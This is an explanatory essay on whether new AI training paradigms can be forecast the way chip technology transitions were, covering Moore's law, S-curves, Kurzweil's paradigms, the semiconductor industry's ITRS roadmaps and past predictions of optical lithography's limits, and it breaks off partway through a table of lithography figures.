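# Can New AI Training Paradigms Be Forecast the Way Chip Technology Transitions Were?

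## Paradigms, S-curves and the comparison with chips

Technology forecasting is the attempt to predict how fast a technology will improve and which methods will produce the improvement. Computer chips are the usual example. From the 1960s onward, the number of transistors on a chip (the tiny switches that do its work) grew so steadily that manufacturers planned around the trend and eventually wrote shared plans, such as the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS).

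AI, like chips, has a measure of progress that appears to grow steadily. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimates each model's time horizon, which is how long a human expert takes on tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-4, from March 2023, had a time horizon of 4 minutes, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), which reanalyses METR's data. METR reported in 2025 that the horizon of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, though Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, dispute that the data support exponential growth. Developers changed how they train models more than once over the same period, which raises the question of whether anyone can forecast the next such change, as chip engineers sometimes could forecast theirs.

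People who plan safeguards for AI care whether new training paradigms can be forecast because they have to guess when models will reach a dangerous level of some ability, such as breaking into computer systems. A new paradigm can change that date, and it can also produce models that the existing safeguards do not fit.

### Moore's law

Moore's law began as a claim about cost. Gordon Moore was director of research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor when he wrote *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965). An integrated circuit is a single piece of silicon that holds many components. Adding components spreads the cost of the silicon and its package over more of them, so each one costs less. But each addition also makes a manufacturing defect more likely, and past a certain point so few chips work that the cost per component rises again. In 1965, the cost per component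 was lowest at about 50 components per chip. Moore judged that this number had been doubling every year, assumed it would keep doubling for another ten, and projected 65,000 components by 1975.

Moore based his forecast on a handful of points, the earliest of them a single transistor from 1959, but it held up well. His 1975 analysis, which he described in *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law* (1995), is more useful to a forecaster because it split the growth into its sources. Chips had become larger, because cleaner manufacturing left fewer defects per area, and the lines on them had become finer. Together these accounted for roughly 60 percent of the progress, which Moore rounded down to half. He attributed the rest to "circuit and device cleverness", meaning mostly that designers had found ways to use area they once wasted. By 1975 the most complex chip on his graph, a kind of memory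 called a charge-coupled device (CCD), had its active parts packed side by side, which left no wasted area to reclaim. So Moore cut his forecast to a doubling every two years. Growth slowed to a rate a little faster than that, closer to what he would have predicted had he used the 60 percent figure.

Moore's law lost one of its sources of growth within about ten years and continued at a slower rate.

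The popular version of Moore's law, a doubling of transistor counts every two years, leaves out the cost of each transistor. Counts and costs no longer move together, so whether the law has ended depends on which one is meant. Nvidia's Rubin processor has 336 billion transistors, as SiliconANGLE reported in *Nvidia debuts Rubin chip with 336B transistors* (2026). But Zvi Or-Bach, who runs the chip company MonolithIC 3D and has a commercial interest in the matter, argued in 2014 that the cost per transistor had stopped falling at the generation of chips labelled 28 nanometres. Google's head of chip packaging supported that claim at a 2023 conference with a chart of flat prices, according to TechSpot's *Google manager claims Moore's Law has been dead for 10 years*. Bajarin (2026), in *Foundry Economics in the AI Age*, finds that the cost is rising at the newest generations.

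### One trend, many S-curves

The standard picture of how a single technique improves is the S-curve, or sigmoid. Progress is slow while engineers learn the technique, then fast, then slow again as they approach its limit. The review *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024) covers several versions. The most common is the logistic curve:

Y = L / (1 + a·e^(−bt))

Here Y is performance at time t, L is the upper limit, and a and b set the curve's position and steepness. While Y is far below L, the curve is almost exponential. It reaches its inflection point at half of L, where growth begins to slow. Measurements from the early part of the curve therefore contain very little information about L, the number forecasters most want.

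Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a 2026 blog essay, uses the world airspeed record, a simple example of several of these curves end to end. The record rose through three or four generations of technology, including propellers and turbojets. Engineers refined each one until it neared its limit, then switched to a better one. The last generation peaked at about 3,500 km/h, nobody wanted to pay for a successor, and the record has stood since.

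Chips had more successors. SemiWiki, a trade site, lists several that one Intel engineer worked on during a thirty-year career. Strained silicon stretches the crystal so that current flows more easily. High-k metal gates use an insulator that leaks less current. FinFETs raise the current's path into a fin so that the gate can control it from three sides, and RibbonFETs surround the path with the gate. Each of these solved a problem that would otherwise have held back further shrinking. Yet it would be hard to tell from a graph of transistor counts alone when they were introduced.

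The same thing happened with whole computers. Until about 2004, smaller transistors used proportionally less power, so engineers could pack in more of them without overheating the chip. Then that relationship, called Dennard scaling, broke down, and processor clock speeds stalled. Manufacturers put several processing cores on each chip instead. Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, find that the cost of computation still fell fast until the mid-2010s, helped by graphics processors (GPUs) and cloud computing, and then fell more slowly.

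Some evidence does not fit the S-curve well. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) cites many studies in which individual technologies improve at a constant yearly rate over the long term, without levelling off. Part of the conflict is probably due to how broadly a technology is defined. In that literature, "integrated circuits" counts as one technology and includes all the transistor techniques just described, so the technology as a whole can improve exponentially even if each technique reaches a limit. Still, it would be a mistake to assume that every method must follow an S-curve on schedule.

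### What counts as a training paradigm

A training paradigm is a broad way of turning computing power and data into AI capability. Language models supply three examples:

- In pretraining, a model guesses the next word over and over across an enormous body of text, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to make its guesses better.
- In training on human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and developers use those choices to push the model toward the kind of answer people prefer.
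- In reinforcement learning on reasoning, a model works through problems in long written steps, and training strengthens whatever led to answers that pass a check.

An incremental improvement, such as cleaner pretraining text or a more efficient way of doing the same arithmetic, makes an existing method work better. A rough test for a new paradigm is whether it gives developers a new activity in which extra computing power improves results. Reinforcement learning on reasoning meets this test because it let developers use computing power to have models practise.

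Human feedback is harder to classify. It introduced a new kind of data, people's judgements, but it can also be seen as a finishing step for a pretrained model. Ge and colleagues divide AI progress into just two technologies, "base" and "reasoning". Base includes pretraining and all later training that does not target reasoning, so human feedback is not a separate paradigm in their scheme. Counting it separately would give three paradigms, and splitting pretraining by type of network or type of data would give more.

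Nobody in this dispute is exactly wrong, but how they count paradigms affects any estimate of the arrival rate, the expected number of new paradigms per year. Counting three instead of two over the same period raises the rate by half. A forecast of "the next paradigm" therefore means little unless the forecaster says how big a change would count.

### Kurzweil's succession of paradigms

The idea that overall progress rests on a series of paradigms owes much to the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) defined a paradigm as "a method or approach to solving a problem" and gave shrinking transistors as his example. He argued that each paradigm follows an S-curve and gives way to another as it nears exhaustion, so overall progress keeps growing exponentially.

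Kurzweil's main evidence was a plot of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century, showing how much speed a thousand dollars bought. The machines came from five paradigms: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law described only the fifth. Growth also sped up, with speed per dollar doubling every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and about every year by the time he was writing. He attributed this to engineers using each generation of tools to build the next, and to success drawing in more money.

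Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, describe Kurzweil's picture as "a cascade of S-curves" and see the same assumptions in "Moore's Law for everything", a phrase OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman used in 2021. Ge and colleagues also accept something like the cascade, but they draw a much less optimistic conclusion from it. They argue that if the AI trend has depended on breakthroughs, it will end when the breakthroughs do, and that nothing guarantees the next one.

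The economist William Nordhaus's *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007) provides evidence for a serious objection. It compares 253 computing devices with arithmetic done by hand. Until the 1940s, performance rose by about 3 percent a year, roughly as fast as productivity in the whole economy. Around 1944, growth accelerated sharply. The cost of a computation fell by 37 percent a year between 1945 and 1980, and by 64 percent a year after 1980 (on a logarithmic scale).

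Mechanical and electromechanical machines had succeeded one another for decades before that break without producing anything like rapid exponential growth. So a succession of paradigms is not enough to produce such growth, and something about electronics in particular seems to have made the difference. Kurzweil can answer that an accelerating curve always looks slow at the start, and Nordhaus himself warned of large errors in his figures for the years before 1945. But the later growth rates are so much higher that errors in the early data would have to be enormous for the change to have been gradual. If Nordhaus is right, one paradigm can contribute vastly more to progress than another, and nobody can infer the speed of progress from the number of paradigms.

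Nordhaus lists seven stages of computing and Kurzweil lists five, because Nordhaus includes manual and mechanical calculation.

### Three dates that forecasters run together

"When will the next paradigm come?" can mean at least three things: when the old method will stop producing worthwhile gains, when someone will invent a replacement, or when the replacement will matter in practice. The answers can be decades apart, and a person who is good at predicting one may be bad at predicting another.

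Engineers can sometimes predict where an old method will reach its limit. A competent engineer could have estimated the top speed of ramjets, as Astral Codex Ten points out, although whether any country would fund something faster was a question for an economist. Moore saw in 1975 that cleverness would bring no further gains. But he also recalled that some in the industry, apparently including himself, had once expected conventional optics to fail at line widths of one micron. By 1995 companies were building factories for 0.25 micron. Failing to see a way past a limit is weak evidence that there isn't one. A method can also become uneconomical while it still works. Moore noted that a typical piece of production equipment cost about $12,000 in 1968 and would soon cost $12 million, and he had come to think that finance would set the pace of progress.

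Inventions tend to be hard to date, even in hindsight. Jean Hoerni thought of the planar transistor, the design on which practical integrated circuits depended, in Fairchild's early days. Fairchild didn't try it for a couple of years because the company could not yet align the four layers of patterning it required. Similarly, written step-by-step reasoning was a popular technique with language models for some time before OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September 2024. Ge and colleagues treat o1 as the start of explicit training for such reasoning, but the paradigm's invention could also be dated to when people first noticed that working in steps helped.

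Practical effect can lag much further behind. *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, from Faster, Please!, cites the classic example of electric light, taken from the economic historian Paul David. The bulb dates from 1879, but only 3 percent of American homes had electric lighting in 1900, and the share did not reach half until the 1920s.

Sometimes an advance never has a practical effect. When Moore cut his forecast in 1975, he delayed the predicted slowdown by five years because he knew that Intel had a larger CCD memory almost ready to announce and a bigger one in development, which would have kept the industry on the old curve for a while. Then engineers discovered that alpha particles from packaging materials were corrupting stored data, and that CCDs were especially sensitive to them. The new memories never went on sale, and the slowdown began at once, so Moore's inside knowledge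 had made his forecast worse.

Kurzweil expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and thought it obvious that three-dimensional circuits would follow, with carbon nanotubes among the leading candidates. If Or-Bach is right that transistor costs stopped falling in the 2010s, Kurzweil's date was about right by that measure. But nanotube computers have not replaced silicon ones. Much of the continued fall in the cost of computing came from GPUs, silicon chips that manufacturers already sold for drawing graphics.

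## How the chip industry wrote and used its roadmaps

Moore and Kurzweil published their forecasts as individuals. In 1992 the American chip industry began to forecast as a group, using a different method. Its engineers assumed that chips would keep improving at the usual rate, then worked out what new technology this would require, and by when.

### From SEMATECH to the ITRS

Competition from Japan prompted the first roadmaps. In the late 1970s Japanese chip makers pooled some of their research with government help, and by the mid-1980s Japan had overtaken the United States in market share. *Semiconductor Technology Roadmaps* (Kyu) describes how the American industry responded. In 1982 its trade group, the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), set up the Semiconductor Research Corporation (SRC), through which companies jointly fund university research. SEMATECH, a consortium of American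 chip makers, followed in 1987 and worked on manufacturing, especially the machines that chip makers buy from suppliers. *Economic Impacts of International R&D Coordination* (Flamm 2009) puts SEMATECH's planned budget at $200 million a year, half of it from the Defense Department.

SEMATECH held roadmap workshops in 1987 and 1988 to plan its own programme. In April 1991, a federal advisory committee and the White House science office gathered nearly 100 people to consider a more ambitious goal, a 0.12-micron manufacturing process by 2000, roughly one generation ahead of existing forecasts. Spencer and Seidel, who both worked at SEMATECH, recall in *International Technology Roadmaps* (2004) a general sense that the industry could speed up, and some doubt about whether it would pay to do so.

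The committee then asked the SIA to take over. Moore chaired the SIA's technology committee, and in November 1992 he opened a three-day workshop in Irving, Texas, which the SRC and SEMATECH had organised. About 200 people from industry, universities and government worked in 11 groups to set out requirements for five generations of chips through 2007. The SIA distributed the results worldwide for free. Eight groups and almost 300 people prepared the 1994 edition, which was called the National Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (NTRS). Another edition followed in 1997.

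By then the leading chip makers and their suppliers were spread across several continents, so in 1998 the SIA invited the industry associations of Europe, Japan, Korea and Taiwan to join. The national roadmap became the ITRS, which was published in full every other year and updated in between. The *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2001 Edition* lists 12 working groups and 839 volunteers. A little over half of the volunteers worked for chip makers, and the rest were split almost evenly between suppliers and research organisations. By 2013 there were 16 groups and well over 1,000 contributors.

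### How a target became a table

Each edition began with an assumption about the pace of progress. For the 1994 edition, the organisers assumed that chip complexity would keep quadrupling every three years for another 15 years. Many experts doubted this, but according to Spencer and Seidel, nobody could agree on how much slower progress would be, so the coordinating committee kept the old rate.

The coordinators translated the assumed pace into physical sizes. A new technology node, or generation of manufacturing, meant shrinking the smallest features to about 0.7 times their previous length. Since 0.7 × 0.7 is roughly 0.5, each transistor then takes up half the area. If a node arrives every T years, the feature size s after t years is:

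s(t) = s(0) × 0.5^(t/2T)

Features shrink by 10.9 percent a year on a three-year cycle and by 15.9 percent a year on a two-year cycle. The 2001 edition assumed a three-year cycle and projected a decrease from 130 nanometres in 2001 to 22 in 2016. These sizes are the half-pitch of a memory chip, which is half the distance from one line to the next.

A node's "year of production" was the year in which one company shipped 10,000 chips a month and a second company began production within three months. The roadmap's dates therefore marked the earliest volume production, when most of the world's factories were still well behind.

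These overall targets went to the working groups, each of which covered an area such as lithography (printing patterns onto silicon with light), wiring, packaging or testing. Each group worked out what its area would have to deliver each year. The groups tied many of their figures to a "driver" in the overall tables, so if the coordinators moved the driver forward by a year, the dependent figures moved with it by default. According to the 2001 edition, the coordinators set ambitious overall targets partly to counter the working groups' tendency to be conservative.

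The size of a DRAM cell, which stores one bit of a computer's main memory, shows what came out of this process. Its area is a × F², where F is the half-pitch and a is a factor that depends on how compactly engineers can lay out the cell. The 2001 figures were:

| Year | 2001 | 2002 | 2003 | 2004 | 2005 | 2006 | 2007 | 2010 | 2013 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-pitch F (nm) | 130 | 115 | 100 | 90 | 80 | 70 | 65 | 45 | 32 | 22 |
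| Layout factor a | 8 | 8 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Cell area (square microns) | 0.135 | 0.106 | 0.060 | 0.049 | 0.038 | 0.029 | 0.025 | 0.0122 | 0.0041 | 0.0019 |
| Colour of the cell-area figure | white | white | yellow | yellow | yellow | yellow | yellow | yellow | red | red |

White meant that manufacturers had a solution and were already optimising it. Yellow meant that a manufacturable solution was known, and red meant that no such solution was known. In this row, the red starts in the first column where the layout factor drops to 4. Finer lines alone, with the factor still at 6, would have given a cell of about 0.0061 square microns in 2013, about 50% larger than the target. Manufacturers probably lacked a way to make the more compact layout, and Kyu reports that the eventual solution involved a radical change to the transistor's structure.

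Engineers called a run of red cells a "red brick wall". The 2001 edition acknowledged that red covered two different situations. In the first, experts expected the industry to reach the figure eventually, perhaps late, but had little confidence in any current proposal. In the second, they thought nobody would ever reach it, either because a workaround would make it irrelevant or because progress would stop. The tables used the same colour for both, so anyone treating them as forecasts can't tell from the colour which one was meant. Readers also tended to take every figure as a firm plan, whatever its colour, which the 2001 edition called "a serious mistake".

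The wall could also move closer without any new technical problem. The 1999 edition placed one at 100 nanometres, which the industry expected to reach by 2005. Two years later, manufacturers were shrinking their chips faster than planned, so the roadmappers thought they might reach that size as early as 2003. The roadmappers still expected trouble at the same size, so in this case the limit was easier to forecast than its date.

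### The design group's numbers

The group responsible for chip design produced some of the most important figures. Andrew Kahng, an engineer at the University of California San Diego who co-chaired the group, explains its methods in *The ITRS Design Technology and System Drivers Roadmap*, a 2013 conference paper.

To estimate the density of logic circuits, the group started with a simple four-transistor gate. It took the gate's area to be 175F², where F is now the half-pitch of the lowest layer of wiring, and doubled that to allow for empty space. At an F of 45 nanometres, this gives about 560 million transistors per square centimetre. As long as the factor of 175 stays constant, density doubles with every node, so a designer can double the number of transistors without making the chip larger. The group therefore fixed the size of a server processor at 260 square millimetres. By 2012 and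 2013, real server processors had reached about 530 square millimetres, partly because designers were adding components that the model left out. Kahng also doubted that the factor of 175 would stay constant once manufacturers adopted new kinds of transistor.

Projecting clock frequency required more judgement. Until 2001, frequency rose faster than transistor speed because designers kept dividing the work into shorter steps. That approach was nearing its limit, so the group tied its frequency projections to transistor speed, which the transistor specialists expected to improve by 17 percent a year. Heat then became the constraint, and in 2007 the group accepted a limit of 130 watts per chip and cut projected frequency growth to 8 percent a year. This let the transistor specialists lower their target to 13 percent, which would have made leaking current easier to control. But they later concluded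 that even a 13 percent target would cause too much leakage, and by 2013 Kahng expected frequency growth of 4 percent.

The group chose the 8 percent figure partly for its effect on research, so comparing it with real processors would not test a neutral forecast. Kahng writes that the frequencies of real products were already visibly flattening, but the group felt that a forecast of zero growth would stall work on transistors and circuits that other kinds of chip needed. To keep power at the limit in its model while frequency rose, the group also had to assume that better design would cut a chip's switching activity by 5 percent a year, a reduction Kahng calls "magic".

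The group published a requirement that a phone's processor use no more than about 2 watts, but it projected that the processor would use 3.5 watts in 2011 and 8.22 watts in 2026, even if every low-power technique on the roadmap arrived on time. Engineers still had to find a way to save the difference.

### How the gaps directed money

The 15-year horizon covered about five generations of chips, and the source of research money depended on how far off each generation was. In Kyu's account, companies were expected to pay for the nearest two themselves, since the remaining work was mostly testing and refining known methods. For the third and fourth, alternative methods existed but were unproven, and the whole research community shared the cost. The fifth had many requirements with no known solution, so universities, government laboratories and consortia would do most of the work.

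Organisations acted on the roadmap. SEMATECH used it as its strategic plan and arranged its own departments to match, according to Spencer and Seidel. When the 1992 roadmap showed too little investment in design, testing and packaging compared with factory processes, SEMATECH's board ordered new programmes in those areas the following year. The federal government also used the roadmap to help set funding priorities. Suppliers had to begin developing a machine years before anyone could buy it, and the roadmap's tables gave them an idea of what customers would want. The Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Issue of ITRS* (2022) singles out equipment and materials companies as users of the roadmap.

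The roadmappers tried not to choose the winning technology. They listed possible solutions as examples, without endorsing any. The roadmap included no budgets or execution plans, and nobody was responsible for meeting a given milestone. Kyu compares the roadmap's role to a neutral consultant's.

"Neutral" is a little generous, because working groups had an interest in making their own problems look important. Kahng is open that his group put the interests of the design-software industry and its researchers first, and often argued for their importance. The group used one of its models to estimate that designing a chip for a portable device cost $25.7 million in 2011, and would have cost about $7.7 billion without the design improvements of 1993 to 2009. Nobody would have paid $7.7 billion to design that chip, so the second figure is more useful for promoting the industry than for estimating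 savings.

A single red cell could also have several possible solutions, each belonging to a different group. If signals moved too slowly through a chip's wires, the answer might be new wiring materials or a chip layout that sent fewer signals over long distances. The tables didn't show which group should be funded to solve the problem. Kahng argued for "shared red bricks", meaning that the groups should decide together where research money would do the most good.

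### Why rivals cooperated

A new generation of chips needs many technologies to be ready at once, and separate companies often supply them. If a new lithography machine is ready two years before the light-sensitive coating it requires, the machine's maker has spent its money too early and the chip maker still cannot build the factory. None of these companies can safely choose a date alone. A shared schedule reduces the risk, even for companies that would otherwise prefer to tell their rivals nothing.

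Rising costs made sharing more attractive. According to Kyu, the cost of a chip factory doubled about every four years and reached $14 billion in 2015. The 2001 edition argued that a single company would struggle to pay for the research that later generations required. Cooperation could reduce duplicate work. For example, competing kinds of lithography machine could use the same design for the moving stage that holds the silicon. The roadmap itself was cheap by comparison. Spencer and Seidel put its cost at about $1 million a year, though that was in the 1990s, when it was still an American project.

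Competitors who meet to agree on when they will introduce new technology could face antitrust trouble. According to Flamm, the roadmap was able to flourish because a 1980s American law gave registered research consortia limited immunity.

Companies cooperated only on what they called "precompetitive" matters. They discussed what the industry would need and roughly how ready each technology was, but kept product designs, manufacturing data and investment plans private. Because companies would not release the data, some of the roadmap's forecasts described technology that already existed. Kahng's students in San Diego had to "predict" chip designs that companies had already developed, and students at Purdue University built theoretical models of existing transistors.

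Companies also competed to beat the roadmap's shared dates. The 2001 edition notes that chip makers often treated the roadmap's figures as targets to reach ahead of schedule, which quickly made parts of it obsolete. Companies with access to the same roadmap also had different commercial results. Kyu points out that Japan's share of the chip market fell almost continuously for 30 years, even though its companies had the same published information as everyone else and remained among the technical leaders.

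### Was the roadmap a self-fulfilling prophecy?

Critics have often called Moore's law a self-fulfilling prophecy, meaning that it came true because people believed it. The roadmap looks like an even clearer case, since the people who made the forecast were also the ones who would carry it out.

It could have worked in two ways. One is the coordination among suppliers just described, in which the parts are ready in 2001 because everyone prepared for 2001. The other is fear of rivals, which Flamm calls the "technology treadmill". A company that slows down gains no advantage if its rivals slow down too, and may lose a great deal if they don't. So each company keeps to the fastest pace it expects from the others, even if all of them would make more money at a slower one. Flamm thinks this was happening before the roadmap existed, when companies planned around Moore's law because they assumed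 their competitors were doing the same.

The best evidence that coordination mattered comes from the 1990s. In 1992 SEMATECH adopted the goal of cutting its members' time between nodes from three years to two. The 1994 roadmap still showed three-year intervals, with the 250-nanometre node due in 1998. That node arrived in 1997, and the industry stayed on a two-year cycle for the next two nodes. Over the same period, the annual decline in quality-adjusted microprocessor prices sped up from about 40 percent to about 62 percent.

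Flamm attributes roughly half of the fall in microprocessor prices in the late 1990s to cheaper manufacturing, and between a sixth and a third of that half, or about 8 to 17 percent of the total decline, to the faster cycle. He considers this an underestimate because his calculation leaves out performance gains from smaller transistors. Even so, the share is modest, and it measures the effect of the faster cycle rather than of the roadmap. Worldwide competition was growing at the same time and could have sped up the industry without a roadmap. There was no chip industry without a roadmap to compare with, and Kyu concludes that cause and effect remain difficult to demonstrate.

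These accounts also come from people with a stake in the subject. Spencer ran SEMATECH, and Flamm helped shape the policy of opening it to foreign companies as a government official. In *Semiconductor Crises and Roadmaps Rescues* (2023), Paolo Gargini credits the roadmaps with guiding the industry through its crises. He led the ITRS for many years and now chairs its successor.

The details also count against the simplest version of the claim, that publishing a date is enough to make it come true. Companies produced 250-nanometre chips before the published date of 1998, and by 2001 they had reached 130 nanometres, three years ahead of the 1994 schedule. Later editions repeatedly projected a return to the slower three-year cycle, but Flamm found in 2009 that companies had mostly ignored calls to slow down. Companies seem to have followed the roadmap when it supported a fast pace and ignored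 it when it suggested a slower one, as one would expect from the treadmill.

A shared target also could not overcome physical limits. The design group kept frequency growth in its tables partly to encourage innovation, but processor frequencies flattened anyway. Moore's law had also held for more than 25 years before the first roadmap, so the roadmap cannot explain the whole trend. Most plausibly, it helped companies do what was already physically possible, somewhat sooner and with less waste.

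Even this weaker effect makes the roadmap a poor test of how well anyone can predict technology. When a date held, the experts might have understood the technology well, or thousands of engineers might have been working to that date. An early arrival could mean that the experts had been too cautious, or that rivals had tried to beat the date. If the industry missed a red target, the roadmappers could fairly say they had labelled it as having no known solution. The 2001 edition presents the exercise as "in the spirit of a challenge", and revisions every year or two make it hard to say which version was the real forecast.

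The colours are a somewhat better test than the dates. When engineers marked a cell red, they were judging the limits of existing methods, and they had no obvious reason to make that judgement come true. If anything, a red cell attracted money meant to prove it wrong. But the engineers had an unusual advantage. For decades, as Kyu notes, they could work out most of a future chip's properties from the size of its features alone. They could therefore foresee a problem 12 years ahead without knowing how to solve it.

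### The end of the ITRS

By 2013 Kahng could see the roadmap weakening. Its resources had not recovered from the 2008–2009 recession, while the number of topics kept growing. Leading companies were opting out more often, partly because they did not want to share competitive data. He warned of a vicious cycle in which fewer participants would make the roadmap less valuable and so attract even fewer.

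The organisers had already begun to change the roadmap's purpose. After a meeting in Taiwan in December 2012, they reorganised the work into seven teams under the name ITRS 2.0. They now started from whole systems, such as smartphones and small servers, and worked out what chips these would require, whereas the old roadmap had started from the transistor and worked upwards. This was a reasonable response to the market, but they gave up the single measure of progress that had made the original roadmap so easy to coordinate around.

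In 2016 the SIA told participants that it would not fund any more roadmaps, as the trade editor Pete Singer reported in *New roadmap, new strategy*. Its official explanation, given in Semiconductor Digest's *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors examines next 15 years of chip innovation*, was that research needs had changed and industry leaders wanted new ways to meet them. The final edition suggested a more specific reason. MIT Technology Review's *Chip Makers Admit Transistors Are About to Stop Shrinking* (2016) reports that the roadmap forecast that shrinking transistors would stop making economic sense after 2021, which would make a plan for keeping up with Moore's law less useful.

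Consolidation among manufacturers had probably also weakened the case for cooperation. As factories became more expensive, many companies stopped building advanced ones and paid specialists such as Taiwan's TSMC to make their chips. The few manufacturers still making the most advanced chips could discuss dates with their suppliers privately, and each had more to lose by revealing its plans.

The IEEE, a professional association of engineers, took over the work in May 2016 under the name International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS). The roadmap still looks 15 years ahead, but its topics now range from new kinds of transistor to cloud computing. The IEEE's *What is the IRDS* calls it "a set of predictions", whereas the ITRS described challenges and requirements. The latest full edition is from 2024, and the IEEE also lists a 2025 update.

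The IRDS does not have the same influence on the industry. Its governing committee in 2023 had members from Europe, Japan and the United States, but none from Taiwan or Korea, where TSMC and Samsung are based. Government scientists now write some of the roadmap. *International Roadmap for Devices and Systems 2024 Metrology* (2025), the chapter on measurement, lists staff of NIST, the American standards agency, as its authors.

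Other organisations publish roadmaps for parts of the field. In 2023 the SRC, which had helped organise the first roadmap, released a US roadmap for microelectronics and advanced packaging, the techniques for joining several chips into one unit. Imec, a Belgian research centre that works with TSMC, Intel, Samsung and Nvidia, publishes a schedule for future generations of transistors. Its 2026 version, described in Tom's Hardware's *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038*, extends to 2038 and depends on new transistor structures and probably on a new generation of lithography machines.

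## Forecasting the end of one lithography technique and the start of the next

Engineers have tried to forecast changes in lithography since the 1970s. They predicted when the main technique, optical lithography, would reach its limit and which techniques would likely replace it. They had an advantage most forecasters lack, a formula for the smallest detail a machine can print. The formula has held up well, but people who used it kept predicting the end of optical lithography too early.

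### How a machine prints a circuit

A chip begins as part of a wafer, a thin disc of silicon. The manufacturer coats the wafer with resist, a chemical that changes when light strikes it. Light shines through a mask, a plate that carries the pattern for one layer of the circuit, and a lens projects the pattern onto the resist. The manufacturer washes away the exposed resist and etches or adds material where the surface is bare. The manufacturer repeats these steps for each layer, lining up the new pattern precisely with the layers beneath it. Lithography accounted for 30 to 40 percent of the cost of making chips, according to the *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors, 2005 Edition, Lithography* (2005).

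The Rayleigh formula gives the smallest detail that a machine can print:

resolution = k1 × wavelength / numerical aperture

Resolution here is a length, so lower is better. The numerical aperture describes how wide a cone of light the lens focuses onto the wafer, and larger lenses have higher numerical apertures. The factor k1 covers almost everything else, including the resist, the mask and how tightly the factory controls its process. Engineers can print finer details by using light of a shorter wavelength, building a larger lens or lowering k1.

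A larger lens has a drawback. It reduces the depth of focus, which is the range of heights over which the image stays sharp:

depth of focus = k2 × wavelength / (numerical aperture)²

The constant k2 in the formula for depth of focus is about 0.5. Doubling the aperture halves the size of the smallest printable detail, but it also cuts the depth of focus to a quarter. If the depth of focus is too small, slight unevenness in the wafer blurs the pattern.

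### The 1.44-micron limit

Experts have confidently predicted the end of optical lithography since 1977. Henderson (1994) reconstructed their reasoning in *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary* after a two-year study in which she interviewed more than a hundred people in the industry.

The machines of the late 1970s used light with a wavelength of 0.436 microns. Experts thought that k1 was about 1.0 and that the aperture could not rise much above 0.167, which gave a smallest detail of about 2.6 microns. They also thought it would be difficult to use light with a wavelength below about 0.24 microns. At that wavelength, the formula gives:

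1.0 × 0.24 / 0.167 = 1.44 microns

They concluded that optical lithography would stop at about 1.4 microns, and that X-rays or beams of electrons, which have much shorter wavelengths, would take over. (Henderson calls 0.24-micron light the "i-line", a name that normally refers to 0.365 microns. With the longer wavelength, the limit would have been about 2.2 microns and the forecast even further off.)

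The number that let them down most was the aperture of 0.167, for which they had three reasons. The dominant machines projected the pattern with mirrors, and it is very difficult to raise the aperture of such mirrors above 0.167. Glass lenses could go higher, but experts regarded lens-making as a mature science with little left to discover. Finally, chip makers wanted a depth of focus three times as large as the resolution, to leave a margin for error. With k1 at 1.0 and k2 at 0.5, this requirement produces the same limit by itself:

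0.5 × wavelength / aperture² = 3 × wavelength / aperture

aperture = 0.5 / 3 ≈ 0.167

The wavelength cancels out, so the cap on the aperture seemed to apply at any wavelength. That left shorter wavelengths as the only practical way to improve resolution.

All three reasons failed within about ten years. In 1978 machine makers introduced the stepper, which exposes a small part of the wafer at a time through a glass lens. Nikon and Canon, Japanese companies with long experience in optics, entered the market in the early 1980s and made breakthroughs in lens design that took Western rivals years to match. Chip makers got better at managing focus, and by the early 1990s the leading ones accepted a depth of focus about equal to the resolution. Changing the 3 in the calculation above to a 1 raises the highest usable aperture from 0.167 to 0.5.

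Meanwhile better resists and tighter process control lowered k1 to about 0.8 in factories and 0.5 in laboratories.

### Why experts mistook habits for limits

People in 1978 would have considered the figure of 0.167 a fact. Henderson attributes this to the years the industry had spent making small improvements to one design. Every leading machine used mirrors and every customer wanted the same margin for focus, so people had no reason to state these facts, let alone question them. She says they mistook "levels of current performance" for absolute limits.

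The formula probably made the mistake easier to make, because once every term has a number, the result looks as if it follows from physics alone. Wavelength is a physical property of light, but k1 and the acceptable depth of focus partly describe what factories and their customers could manage at the time.

The mistake could easily have gone unnoticed. Henderson points out that if X-ray machines had arrived on schedule, historians could have said that optical lithography ran out of wavelengths, just as the formula predicted. Her plot of the smallest printable feature over time looks much like the standard S-curve. An S-curve that fits well afterwards is therefore weak evidence that anyone could have used it to forecast.

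A forecast of this kind can be self-fulfilling if it moves money to the rival technique. Some money did move, and IBM alone spent more than a billion dollars on X-ray lithography. But the makers of optical machines also kept investing, so rivals had to print finer and finer details to compete. The first X-ray machines were supposed to print details of 1 to 1.5 microns, but by 1994 they would have needed to reach about 0.1 microns.

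In 1994 experts were still predicting a limit. They told Henderson that optical lithography would stop at about 0.20 microns, which meant that, at the rate of progress at the time, chip makers would replace it for their most advanced work within three or four years. Optical machines reached 0.13 microns in 2001 and kept improving.

### What later machines achieved

The numerical aperture equals the sine of the widest angle at which light reaches the wafer, multiplied by the refractive index of the medium between the lens and the wafer. Air has an index of about 1, so a lens in air cannot have an aperture above 1. In 2005 machine makers introduced immersion lithography, which fills the gap with water, and the aperture eventually rose to 1.35. Goossens's *The amazing longevity of Moore's Law* gives that figure and reports that k1 has fallen below 0.30 for the most demanding layers. Extreme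 ultraviolet (EUV) light, which manufacturers now use for their finest patterns, has a wavelength of only 13.5 nanometres.

Putting these numbers into the formula gives:

| Case | Wavelength (nm) | Numerical aperture | k1 | Smallest detail (nm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
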